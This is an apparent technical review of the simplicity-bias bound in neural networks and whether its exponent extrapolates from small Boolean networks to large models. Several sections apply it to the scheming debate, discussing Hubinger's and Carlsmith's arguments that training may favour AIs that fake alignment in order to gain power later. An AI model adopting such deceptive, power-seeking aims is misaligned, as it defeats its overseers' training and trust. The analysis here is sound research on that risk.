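# Extrapolating simplicity-bias exponents from small networks to large models

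## The simplicity-bias bound and why its scale matters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start at random values, and training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network with random parameters to compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Since 2018 the physicist Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford have argued that the probability of a function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description. They express this as an upper bound with two constants, an exponent that sets how steeply the probability falls and an offset. Most measurements of the exponent come from systems whose outputs are tens to a few hundred bits long.

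Writers on AI risk have since applied the idea to much larger models. Some argue that training will tend to produce AIs with hidden goals because such goals can be simpler than the intended one. The strength of that argument depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured on a model of the size they have in mind.

### From parameters to functions

Take a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, also 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs, and a truth table lists the output for each. This one belongs to the function that copies its first input and ignores the other two:

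| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs, read from top to bottom, form the string 00001111. For our purposes, that string is the function. Eight rows with two choices each allow 2⁸ = 256 functions of three inputs, and in general n inputs give 2ⁿ rows and 2^(2ⁿ) functions.

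The smallest network that can compute the copying function is a perceptron with three weights, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is above zero. The weights 3, −1, −1 compute it, as do 5, −2, −1 and infinitely many others. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) made this term precise. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute f.

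For the perceptron, we can calculate the prior. If the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the copying function appears when w₂ and w₃ are negative and w₁ is larger than the sum of their absolute values. This happens about 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% if all 256 functions were equally likely. The function that always outputs 0 requires only that all three weights be negative, so its probability is exactly 1/8. More generally, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) that a perceptron of this kind with n inputs produces the all-zeros table with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 7 that is 1/128, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely.

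### Complexity and the bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of half a million zeros followed by half a million ones has a very short program, while a typical string of a million coin flips has none much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Theorists usually drop this constant because it becomes negligible for long strings, but it can matter when comparing descriptions whose lengths differ by only a few bits. No general method can compute K, because no general method can tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever halt.

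Experimenters therefore use a computable proxy, K̃. The most common one is based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and counts the new patterns. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, average the counts for the string read forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A string of identical symbols scores only the logarithm, so 00000000 scores 3 bits. The copying function's 00001111 breaks into three patterns in either direction and scores 9 bits, one more than its length, which shows that the measure can be inaccurate for very short strings. For image classifiers, where a truth table has no natural order, Valle Pérez and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which measures how densely the network's decision boundaries lie around the data.

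Dingle and colleagues' bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b)

Dingle and colleagues adapted the simplicity-bias bound from a theorem about random programs that Leonid Levin published in 1974. The exponent a and the constant b depend on the map and the proxy but not on the individual function. They expect a to be within a factor of about ten of 1, and b to be near 0 unless data show otherwise. Notation varies between papers. Valle Pérez and colleagues write +b in their main formula, and the 2019 perceptron paper swaps the two letters.

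For the copying function, a = 1 and b = 0 would give an upper bound of 2⁻⁹, about 0.2%, which the true probability of 2.7% exceeds. With a = 0.4, the bound rises to about 8% and holds. The exponent therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how the proxy's bits convert to real ones, so an exponent measured with Lempel–Ziv cannot simply be carried over to another complexity measure, even for the same network.

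With a = 0.4, the upper bound on the function's probability is 2^−3.6, or 3.6 bits, while its actual −log₂ P(f) is 5.2 bits, which leaves 1.6 bits of slack. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a simple function may be much rarer than it allows. Dingle and colleagues expect an output drawn by random sampling to lie close to the bound on a logarithmic scale, but they don't expect this of an output picked uniformly from the list of all possible outputs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that the bound doesn't force a map to be biased. If all functions were equally probable, the bound would still hold, but it would be loose for the simple ones.

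The bound also requires a limited-complexity map, meaning one whose own description is much shorter than the descriptions of its typical outputs. A network's parameter-function map on Boolean inputs meets this condition. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the map's description (read the parameters, fill in the architecture, evaluate it on every input) grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits, while the truth table doubles in length with each added bit. Dingle and colleagues built a map that does not meet the condition by multiplying 32-bit inputs by a 32 × 32 matrix of random plus and minus ones and keeping the signs. Some of its outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rare ones.

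A random network may not be likely to turn out simple even if any given simple function is likelier than any given complex one, because complex functions are vastly more numerous. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates these two claims. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) combined the two effects for networks with seven Boolean inputs. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K and the probability of each falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. A random network of this kind is therefore about as likely to land on a complex function as on a simple one, even though each particular simple function is enormously more probable than each particular complex one.

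### Three sizes

"Scaling up" a network can mean three different things. A useful example is Valle Pérez and colleagues' Boolean network, which had seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, or about 2,000 parameters. Its truth table had 128 bits, and the functions it computed ranged in complexity from a few bits to roughly 128.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is big enough to express essentially all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits, adding parameters should change P(f) little, because the bound depends on the function's complexity and depends on the architecture only through a and b. If they are right, an exponent measured at 2,000 parameters may also hold at two million, provided the inputs are still the same seven bits.

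The length of the truth table is partly the experimenter's choice. A function here means a list of outputs on a chosen set of inputs, so the same image classifier has a 100-bit table on 100 images and a 1,000-bit table on 1,000. Chris Mingard's summary of this research, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, gives an example with 100 handwritten digits sorted into odd and even. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label them, but in a sample of ten million random networks, some labellings appeared with a probability as high as 0.05.

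A function's complexity can stay nearly constant while its table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At twenty inputs, the table for "copy the first input" has about a million bits, but the function's description is hardly longer than it is at a few inputs. Direct counting also explores complexity less than any other measure of size. In a hundred million random draws, a function with a probability well below 10⁻⁸ will most likely not appear at all. Such counts can therefore check the bound only for functions with probabilities down to about 2⁻²⁷, however long the table is.

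An exponent may therefore stay constant as one of these sizes grows and drift as another does. The relation between the sizes is also different in large language models. The small Boolean network had far more parameters than it needed to fill in its 128 rows in any possible way. A language model's table has a row for every possible prompt, which makes it vastly longer than the model's list of parameters. The model can therefore express only a tiny fraction of the conceivable functions, and the length of its parameter list limits the complexity of any function it computes. Adding parameters to such a model adds new, more complex functions as well as giving more room to the old ones.

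### Why anyone needs the exponent for large models

The demand for such extrapolations comes mainly from the debate about scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines schemers as AIs that aim to do well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, aware of its situation and trained with ordinary methods.

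The best-known version of the simplicity argument for expecting schemers is Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger pictures a model as a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. Models that perform well need much the same world model and planner, so they differ in description length mainly because of their goals. A model that sincerely wants what its trainers want must have that whole objective, or a reliable pointer to it, written into its weights. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as "gold coins", and will work out at run time that it should behave as its trainers want. The simplest schemer would then be simpler than the simplest sincere model, so training that favours simplicity would favour the schemer. Hubinger leans towards thinking that training does favour simplicity, partly because of the Oxford group's comparisons between SGD and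 random sampling.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about both the selection and its size. In *Simplicity arguments*, he finds it plausible that training rewards compact algorithms because they free parameters for other uses. On the evidence that the random starting distribution itself favours simple functions, he writes "I haven't investigated this in any depth". One summary of Levin's theorem struck him as close to vacuous, because for any distribution one can design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever is probable, and then "simple" just means "likely". In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope make the same objection to the whole argument. If simplicity is another word for likelihood, they argue, intuitions about which goals are simple tell us nothing about which are likely. The precondition on the map partly answers this objection because it ties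 probability to a notion of complexity fixed in advance, and the random matrix shows that the tie can fail. Carlsmith regards the experiments with Lempel–Ziv complexity as more substantive than the theorem.

Carlsmith's first estimate of the size of the saving is generous. Suppose a trillion-parameter model spends 1% of its capacity on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so a schemer that left honesty out of its goal would save at most a million. But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway, if only to fake it. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional complexity of the goal given the world model, K(g|h), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal g given the world model h. The goal then only has to point to a concept the model already has. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointers to them would need at most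 50 bits on average. Carlsmith allots one parameter to each bit, assumes that the simplest sincere goal has an average pointer, and gets a saving of at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He concludes that the simplicity differences may be quite small, and gives the argument little independent weight. He also doubts the prediction that strong selection for simplicity would produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising hydrogen, whatever its training had been about.

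A small share of capacity is not the same as small odds, though. Suppose two functions both sit exactly at their ceilings. Dividing one bound by the other cancels b and leaves

odds = 2^(aΔK)

where ΔK is the difference between their complexities in bits. *How complex are myopic imitators?*, a forum post, reasons in a similar way: it models training as a random draw among the programs that fit the data, weighted by simplicity, and compares programs by the ratio of their probabilities. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and whether the formula applies at all to two goals inside one trained model is a separate problem.

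Taken at face value with ΔK = 20, the formula gives odds of 2⁶ = 64 to 1 at a = 0.3, which is close to the 0.32 that Dingle and colleagues estimated for a map from RNA sequences to folded shapes. At a = 1, the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million to 1. Other pressures in training, such as pressure against a schemer's extra reasoning, might outweigh odds of 64 to 1, but a million to 1 is much harder to offset. Carlsmith's ceiling of 50 bits gives about 33,000 to 1 at the lower exponent and 10¹⁵ to 1 at the higher.

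Hubinger ends his talk by asking how many bits "underwater" the sincere model is, contrasting 10 with 10,000. At 10,000 bits the exponent hardly matters, because even a = 0.01 gives odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. At 10 bits the odds are 8 to 1 for a = 0.3 and about a thousand to 1 for a = 1. The exponent matters most when the difference is tens of bits, and Carlsmith's cap falls in that range.

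## What theory predicts for the exponent and the constant as functions grow

The argument for the simplicity-bias bound has two parts. The first is a proof with no adjustable constants. In the second, Dingle and colleagues replace the uncomputable K with a proxy K̃ and use a and b to account for any resulting error. Scaling up affects the two parts differently.

### Deriving the bound

Let M be a map whose inputs are the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. For a neural network, an input to M is a complete setting of the parameters in binary, and the output x is the truth table the network computes with those parameters. The proof constructs a short description of x in two stages.

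First, a program runs through all 2ⁿ inputs, applies M to each one, and lists every output with its probability P(x), which is the share of inputs that lead to it. Given M and n, this program is only a few lines long, and it is the same for every x. It might take impractically long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length.

The second stage picks x out of the list with a Shannon–Fano–Elias code, which gives shorter codewords to more probable outputs. The code lays the outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in a fixed order, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Any binary fraction that falls inside a stretch identifies that output. Shorter stretches need more binary digits, so the codeword for x has about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. In the three-input perceptron, the all-zeros function has probability 1/8 and gets a 4-bit codeword. The copying function, at 2.7%,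 needs 6 or 7 bits.

The name, together with M and n, is enough to print x, so the shortest program for x cannot be much longer than the name:

K(x|M,n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + O(1)

Here K(x|M,n) is the conditional complexity of x given M and n, and O(1) stands for a number of bits that stays below some fixed limit however large x becomes. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|M,n) + O(1))

A probable output has a short description, so an output without one cannot be probable. It does not follow that a simple output is probable, and this gap matters for large networks.

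The next step removes the conditioning on M and n. Being given M and n lengthens the shortest description of x by at most a constant, so K(x|M,n) ≤ K(x) + O(1). A program that isn't given them can generate them first, so K(x) ≤ K(x|M,n) + K(M) + K(n) + O(1). If K(M) + K(n) and the constants are much smaller than K(x), then K(x) can replace K(x|M,n), and the bound no longer depends on the map.

Dingle and colleagues then go beyond the proof by replacing K(x) with aK̃(x) + b. They call this an ansatz, meaning an assumed form that they justify by checking it against data. No theorem guarantees that a single pair of constants a and b will work for a given map, or that the same pair will work for a larger version of it.

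### Five conditions

Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to be useful for maps that meet five conditions:

1. **Limited complexity.** The description of the map and its input size must be much shorter than that of a typical output, so K(M) + K(n) ≪ K(x).
2. **Redundancy.** There must be many more inputs than outputs, or no output could be much more common than another.
3. **Size.** There must be many possible outputs, to avoid accidents of small numbers.
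4. **Nonlinearity.** A linear map cannot favour any of its outputs.
5. **Good behaviour.** The map must not produce mostly pseudorandom strings. The digits of π have a short program, but a compressor scores them as random.

Valle Pérez and colleagues checked these five conditions for neural networks. Their seven-input network easily meets the redundancy condition because it has floating-point parameters and only Boolean outputs, and a ReLU network is nonlinear. They consider good behaviour the least understood condition. Their evidence for it is that they never saw a function with both high probability and high Lempel–Ziv complexity.

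The random matrix fails the first condition. Describing a 32 × 32 matrix of independent random signs takes 1,024 bits, while each output has only 32. An output mostly reflects the particular matrix, so there is no reason to expect the common outputs to be simple. The gap widens for larger matrices, because the description length grows with the square of the matrix's side and the output length only in proportion to the side.

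Dingle and colleagues also saw the bias disappear gradually. They built 20 × 20 matrices in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. For 25,000 of these, they compared the average complexity of the possible outputs with that of the outputs random inputs produce. Random inputs gave clearly simpler outputs only when the first row was very simple. They note that there is no general theory of where the change happens.

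In a freshly initialised network, the weights are the input to the map, so the map's description stays short however many weights there are. If the weights start from pretrained values instead, those values become part of the map, and the unconditional bound no longer applies to changes made from that starting point.

A short description is not enough to produce a bias, either. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) covers the logistic map, a one-line formula applied repeatedly, with a parameter μ. When μ was drawn from the whole range between 0 and 4, simple outputs were much more common, with a slope equivalent to a ≈ 0.6 in powers of two. When μ was drawn from 3.57 to 4, where chaos is common, the slope fell to about 0.13, and with μ fixed at 4 the outputs were almost equally likely. Since the formula did not change, a depends on the distribution of inputs as well as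 on the map. For a neural network, the corresponding distribution is that of the initial weights.

### Extrapolating upwards

The proof of the simplicity-bias formula covers only large systems, in the limit of large K(x). The surprise was that the formula also worked on small ones. Dingle and colleagues conjectured that their results "approximately apply well outside the domain where they can be proven to hold".

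The proved upper bound on probability is almost uninformative for a seven-input network. Suppose that K(M), K(n) and the other constants add up to only 128 bits, about sixteen characters of text and too little to describe the network in any ordinary programming language. No truth table in this system needs much more than 128 bits, so the bound would be about 1 or higher for every function. The good fit at this scale is therefore an empirical finding.

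The bound fits very small systems badly, but two findings suggest that it should become more accurate as systems grow. Dingle and colleagues saw much less simplicity bias in RNA sequences of around 10 letters than in sequences of 55. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis later reported in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) that the bound typically works better as the numbers of inputs and outputs grow.

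The overheads should also stay small, according to a rough calculation that comes from none of these papers. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has n = 1.6 × 10¹³, which takes 44 bits to write down. A program that evaluates a transformer might take tens of thousands of bits. If the function itself takes billions of bits to describe, these overheads are a negligible fraction of K.

They are negligible only relative to K(x), though. With K(x) = 10⁹ and an allowance of 10,000 bits, the theorem fixes the lower bound on −log₂ P(x) to within one part in 100,000, but the corresponding upper bound on P(x) is still uncertain by a factor of 2^10,000. The theorem can therefore be used to estimate roughly how improbable a function must at least be, but not to determine which of two functions is likelier when their complexities differ by 20 bits.

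The O(1) allowance does not necessarily cancel when one bound is divided by the other to get b, because O(1) only limits the size of an error, which can differ between outputs. For example, M and n may help a great deal in describing one function and not at all in describing another. Writing b as a constant assumes there is no such variation.

On small maps the variation is modest but visible. The 2019 paper by Dingle and colleagues gives a way to measure the average. The quantities 2^(−K(x|M,n)) sum to at most 1 over all outputs, so any excess in the sum of the fitted upper bounds comes from the O(1) terms. For their maps, the sum was roughly 10 or 100, which corresponds to between 3 and 7 bits.

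In *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) predicted the frequencies of 17 coarse shapes into which random RNA molecules of 100 letters fold. They used only each shape's complexity, with a = 1 and b = 0 chosen in advance, and smoothed the predictions slightly. The logarithms of the predicted and true frequencies had a correlation of 0.74, but all 17 predictions were too low and added up to only 0.11. The most common shape had a true frequency of 31%, compared with a prediction of 2.6%. Across the 17 shapes, the predictions were too low by factors of about 2 to 450 (1 to 9 bits). Two shapes with equal complexity scores could therefore differ in probability by a factor of about 200.

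The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain why the O(1) terms, which "could in principle dominate", can be ignored. It notes that much of computer science and physics also ignores such terms successfully.

### The slope as an exchange rate

Dingle and colleagues also give a way to predict a without fitting it. They expect the bound to fall to about 1/N_O for the most complex output, where N_O is the number of different outputs. Setting 2^(−aK̃) equal to 1/N_O at the largest complexity gives

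a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃

This assumes b ≈ 0, their default. With b = 0, the upper bound on the probability of a zero-complexity output is exactly 1. Their estimates of b from samples of four maps ranged from −4.4 to 3.2.

One of the four is a model of financial trading whose output is a string of 40 buy-or-sell signals. All 2⁴⁰ strings are possible, so log₂ N_O is 40. Dingle and colleagues report a = 0.60, so the formula implies that their Lempel–Ziv measure of the most complex string is about 67 bits. No 40-bit string needs much more than 40 bits to describe, so the measure overestimates complexity, and multiplying by a corrects for this.

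The RNA map's value of a = 0.32 combines two such corrections. The 55-letter molecules can fold into roughly 10¹³ structures, or about 43 bits. Dingle and colleagues wrote each structure as a string of 110 binary digits and gave the most complex one a score of about 135 bits. Part of the difference is the usual Lempel–Ziv overestimate. The rest arises because the notation allows far more strings than there are structures, and the compressor does not use the rules of RNA folding.

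If K̃ were the true complexity, a would be 1 for every map that meets the first condition. At least one of the N_O outputs must need about log₂ N_O bits, because there are fewer than N_O shorter programs. No output needs much more than that, because a program can list all the outputs and pick one by its position. The largest true complexity is therefore about log₂ N_O, and the ratio is 1.

In their 2019 paper, Dingle and colleagues build this in by rescaling the Lempel–Ziv score C:

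K̃ = log₂(N_O) × (C − min C) / (max C − min C)

The rescaled complexity runs from 0 to log₂ N_O, so the slope formula gives a = 1. The 2022 RNA study could therefore set a = 1 before looking at any data. Rescaling removes the arbitrary part of the slope, but it can't correct errors in the proxy's ranking of outputs.

The formula also predicts that, if a network can express every truth table, the raw Lempel–Ziv exponent should rise from around 0.6 for tables of 40 bits towards 1 for very long ones. This is because the Lempel–Ziv measure overestimates the complexity of short random strings, but its score for a random string approaches the string's length as the string grows. The rise would come only from a change in the units of complexity, but an experimenter might mistake it for a stronger simplicity bias in larger systems.

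The same reasoning applies to the odds in the scheming debate. Carlsmith's upper limit of 50 bits on the advantage of a schemer's goal over a non-schemer's comes from counting pointers to concepts, which are close to true bits. The RNA exponent of about 0.3 is the wrong rate here because it converts inflated bits. With the theoretical value, a = 1, the upper bounds on the two goals' probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰. Under the theorem, the actual odds can be very different, because each probability can lie far below its bound and each bound has its own O(1) error.

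### When the parameters run out

The slope formula depends on N_O, which scales in two different ways as models grow. Valle Pérez and colleagues confirmed that their seven-input network can express almost all 2¹²⁸ possible functions. For such a network, log₂ N_O is the length of the truth table. In a language model, the parameters limit N_O instead.

The trillion-parameter model above has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of parameters, so it can compute at most 2 to that power different functions. If it reads text in units called tokens and has a vocabulary of 50,000 of them, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token prompts. Even if the model answered only yes or no, the table of its answers to those prompts would take up about eight times as many bits as its parameters. For ten-token prompts, the table would have roughly 10⁴⁷ rows.

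A perceptron with n Boolean inputs and an adjustable threshold illustrates how such a limit affects the exponent. An upper bound from the 1960s limits the number of functions it can compute to about 2^(n² − log₂(n!) + 1). *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) proves that this count is correct as n becomes large.

For n = 20 there are at most about 2³⁴⁰ such functions, each with a truth table of 1,048,576 bits. The rest of this calculation is an illustration and not Xie's. If the proxy accounts for the fact that 20 weights and a threshold generate every table, it will give the most complex one about 340 bits, and a will be close to 1. If the proxy scores a typical table as random, it will give about a million bits, and a will be about 340/1,048,576, or 0.0003. The two values of a differ by a factor of about 3,000 even though the network and its prior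 are the same.

Lempel–Ziv would probably fall between these extremes. Each setting of the first twelve inputs gives a block of 256 rows, one for each setting of the other eight. The first twelve inputs affect a block only by shifting the sum, which can produce at most 257 different blocks. The full table has 4,096 blocks, so many must repeat, and a compressor can exploit that. But it would still have to record which block comes where, which would probably take far more than 340 bits.

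Adding hidden units moves a network from one regime to the other. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) has a counting argument for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. In that argument, the output unit adds at most about n bits for each hidden unit. Combining this with the count for a single unit gives a minimum size for a network that can express everything:

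| Inputs | Length of truth table (bits) | Capacity per hidden unit (bits, at most) | Hidden units needed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 45 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 89 | 12 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 360 | 2,900 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 823 | 1.3 million |

These are minimums for threshold units, and a real network may need many more. Seven inputs are convenient for an experiment because a layer of 40 units is ample at that size, whereas no network that anyone could build would be fully expressive at 100 inputs. *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018) describes a similar transition in a single unit that applies its threshold to a polynomial instead of a weighted sum. The unit can compute every Boolean function once the polynomial's degree reaches n, but at low degree it may compute only a relatively small fraction of them.

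In true bits, a stays at 1 in both regimes, because the argument about listing the outputs doesn't depend on how N_O compares with the length of the table. The measured exponent can collapse only because the proxy fails to detect structure. The original proof does not guarantee that a practical compressor will find short descriptions of probable functions, since its first stage runs through every setting of the parameters. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that the proof relies on unlimited running time and that its extension to programs with a time limit is unclear.

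*Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) reviews two partial substitutes. Antunes and Fortnow proved a time-limited version for any distribution that a fast algorithm can sample from, assuming that randomness gives algorithms little extra power. Lu, Oliveira and Zimand proved a version without such an assumption by letting the program use random bits that don't count towards its length. Drawing a network's weights and filling in its truth table is fast relative to the table's length, so these results should apply. They guarantee that a short and reasonably fast program exists for each probable function, but they give no method for finding it, and Lempel–Ziv compression looks only for repeated patterns.

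A language model may also fail the redundancy condition. Two slightly different settings of its parameters may agree on a few thousand prompts and still disagree somewhere among the 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If a function means the complete table, then nearly every setting may compute a different function, apart from symmetries such as reordering the units in a layer. No function would then gain much probability from being shared by many settings, and the bound would hold without implying a strong preference for simple functions. The bias returns if two functions count as the same when they agree on a chosen set of prompts, or when they nearly agree everywhere. The exponent then also depends on how sameness is defined.

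### How small errors grow

Even with a good proxy, a tiny error in a can matter enormously at scale. Suppose that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^(cK) for some constant c, and that each of them has a probability near its ceiling, 2^(−aK−b). Multiplying the two gives the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K, which is proportional to

2^((c − a)K)

If a equals c, the total probability is the same at every complexity, as Mingard and colleagues found for ordinary seven-input networks. The slope formula already assumes this equality. If there are 2^(cK̃) functions at each complexity, then N_O is about 2^(c × max K̃), and the formula gives a ≈ c.

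Suppose a is 0.01 less than c. The figures here are simple arithmetic, not a result from the literature. At K = 128, functions at the complex end have 2^1.28, or about 2.4, times as much total probability as those at the simple end, a difference an experiment could easily miss. At K = 10⁶ the factor is 2^10,000, so a random network would almost certainly compute a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues deliberately produced a tilt of this kind in networks with the tanh activation function, for which a wider spread of initial weights, σ_w, weakens the simplicity bias. At σ_w = 8, they estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That factor is equivalent to 83 bits, but the number of functions grows by about 128 bits between the simple end and the complex end, which leaves a net tilt of about 45 bits towards complexity.

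Training did not make up the difference. In an experiment with 100 training examples, 10,000 samples from the σ_w = 8 network included no solution with a complexity below about 70, and 10,000 from the σ_w = 1 network included none above about 70. Over 128 bits, the 45-bit deficit corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.35 in a. Over a million bits, the same deficit would correspond to a shortfall of 0.000045.

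No fit to a small system is nearly that precise. Direct counting can measure probabilities down to about 2⁻²⁷, and a one-bit error over that range shifts the slope by roughly 4%. The balance between a and c at large scale therefore has to come from theory or from measurements on large systems.

Because probabilities must sum to 1, a also constrains b. If a is below c and typical functions have probabilities near their upper bounds, the total probability of the most complex functions exceeds 1 unless b is at least (c − a)K. For example, if c − a is 0.01 and the maximum complexity is a million bits, b must be at least 10,000. The default b ≈ 0 can therefore hold for larger functions only if a stays close to or above c, or if most of the complex functions fall well below the bound.

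The relation need not stay exponential in K. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at fixed precision. These networks can carry out any computation, as can a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Musat proved that the smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute a function grows as K/log₂ K. The norm grows more slowly than K because, although the value of each weight holds only a few bits, the position of a non-zero weight carries more information in a larger matrix. By this formula, a non-zero weight stores about 7 bits at K = 128 and about 20 at K = 10⁶.

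Musat shows that P(f) cannot fall exponentially with the norm, even though common initial distributions make large weights rare. The number of functions grows as 2^K, faster than any exponential in K/log₂ K, so the probabilities could not add up to 1. If P(f) could fall this way, the exponent measured against K would shrink by a factor of nearly three between those two sizes.

Random sampling of the weights doesn't give the clean 2^(−K) law either. Musat considered networks of growing width whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms almost never appear. If it stays finite, almost every network runs without producing an output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still produce a sensible prior over programs. The favorable results for small fully connected networks therefore don't automatically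 carry over to networks that can run arbitrary programs.

An error in a matters much less when comparing two functions of nearly equal complexity. The ratio of their ceilings is 2^(aΔK), so the error is multiplied by the difference ΔK, not the total K. With ΔK = 20, an error of 0.01 changes the ratio by only about 15%, even if both functions take a billion bits to describe. The O(1) terms hardly matter for a billion-bit function taken alone, but they can matter a great deal in this comparison. The 1 to 9 bits by which the RNA predictions missed would already be a large part of a 20-bit difference, and the theorem permits errors of thousands of bits in a large model.

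## Whether simple functions stay probable in large networks

The simplicity-bias bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can have any probability below its ceiling, including zero. The odds in the scheming debate came from dividing one ceiling by another, which ignores any gap between a goal's probability and its ceiling. At a = 1, a goal that is 20 bits simpler than its rival is no more probable if it falls 20 bits below its ceiling and the rival is at its own. The odds therefore depend on how large this gap is for simple functions, and whether it grows with the network.

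### Two separate claims

A forum discussion of the Oxford group's results turned on the difference between two claims:

- Every probable function is simple.
- Every simple function is probable.

The upper bound supports only the claim that probable functions are simple. As one commenter pointed out, that would be true even of a network that could compute only linear functions. Any simple function the network couldn't compute would have probability zero, which satisfies the bound.

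A prior that helps with learning also has to make simple functions probable. Consider a Bayesian learner that starts with the prior over functions, drops every function that contradicts a label it has seen, and predicts with the rest. On each example it loses −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. When the labels come from a function f, its total loss over any number of examples is at most −log₂ P(f).

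Suppose f has a 30-bit description. The learner loses at most 40 bits in total if the slack is 10 bits, and at most 10,030 bits if the slack is 10,000 bits. Guessing yes-or-no labels by coin flip loses one bit per example, so the second guarantee would be no better than guessing for the first 10,030 examples, even though f is very simple.

A defender of the Oxford results agreed in the same discussion that some simple functions have small volumes in parameter space. For example, copying a binary string bit by bit is very simple, but a fully connected network trained only on copying odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones, because it has no compact way to express the rule "output n equals input n".

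### Why universal machines have a lower bound

Levin's coding theorem, from which Dingle and colleagues adapted their bound, covers both claims. It concerns a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, that reads random bits as its program. Each program marks its own end, so the machine stops reading there.

The lower bound takes one step. Some program of K(x) bits prints x, and the first K(x) random bits match that program with probability 2^(−K(x)). Together with the upper bound, this gives

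2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

The slack of every output is therefore below a fixed number of bits.

A simple function f has a short program in a general-purpose language, but a network's parameter-function map does not treat its parameters as such a program, so the network may have no short way to select f. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, consider the upper bound on an output's probability more fundamental than the lower bound. If a simple map often produced a particular complex output, it would in effect be creating information. No similar problem arises if a simple output is rare.

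An extreme example for the three-input perceptron is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of the first two inputs is 1, whose truth table is 00111100. The perceptron outputs 1 for the inputs 100 and 010 only if w₁ and w₂ are both positive. Their sum is then positive too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 for 110. No weights therefore compute this function, and its probability is zero.

### Simple outputs that rarely appear

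Alaskandarani and Dingle studied such outputs in four maps:

- a finite state transducer, a machine with a small fixed memory that turned 30 random bits into 30 output bits;
- economic time series from the World Bank, cut down to 16 bits each;
- the folded shapes of a million random RNA sequences, each 35 letters long;
- polynomial curves with 14 random coefficients, recorded as strings of ups and downs.

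All four plots of probability against complexity had the same triangular shape. Some outputs lay along the upper bound, and at each level of complexity many others lay far below it. In the transducer, some outputs at almost every complexity from 14 to 46 bits had probabilities near 10⁻⁸, so a very simple output could be as rare as a very complex one. The same triangle appears in essentially every case of simplicity bias that Alaskandarani and Dingle know of, with one clear exception, a small system of tile shapes.

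The triangle also appears in maps where researchers have listed every possible input, so it is not a sampling accident. Poor compression cannot explain it either, because if Lempel–Ziv missed a pattern, it would score a simple output as complex and put it above the bound. Partial sampling probably understates the slack, since a million draws cannot register a frequency below one in a million.

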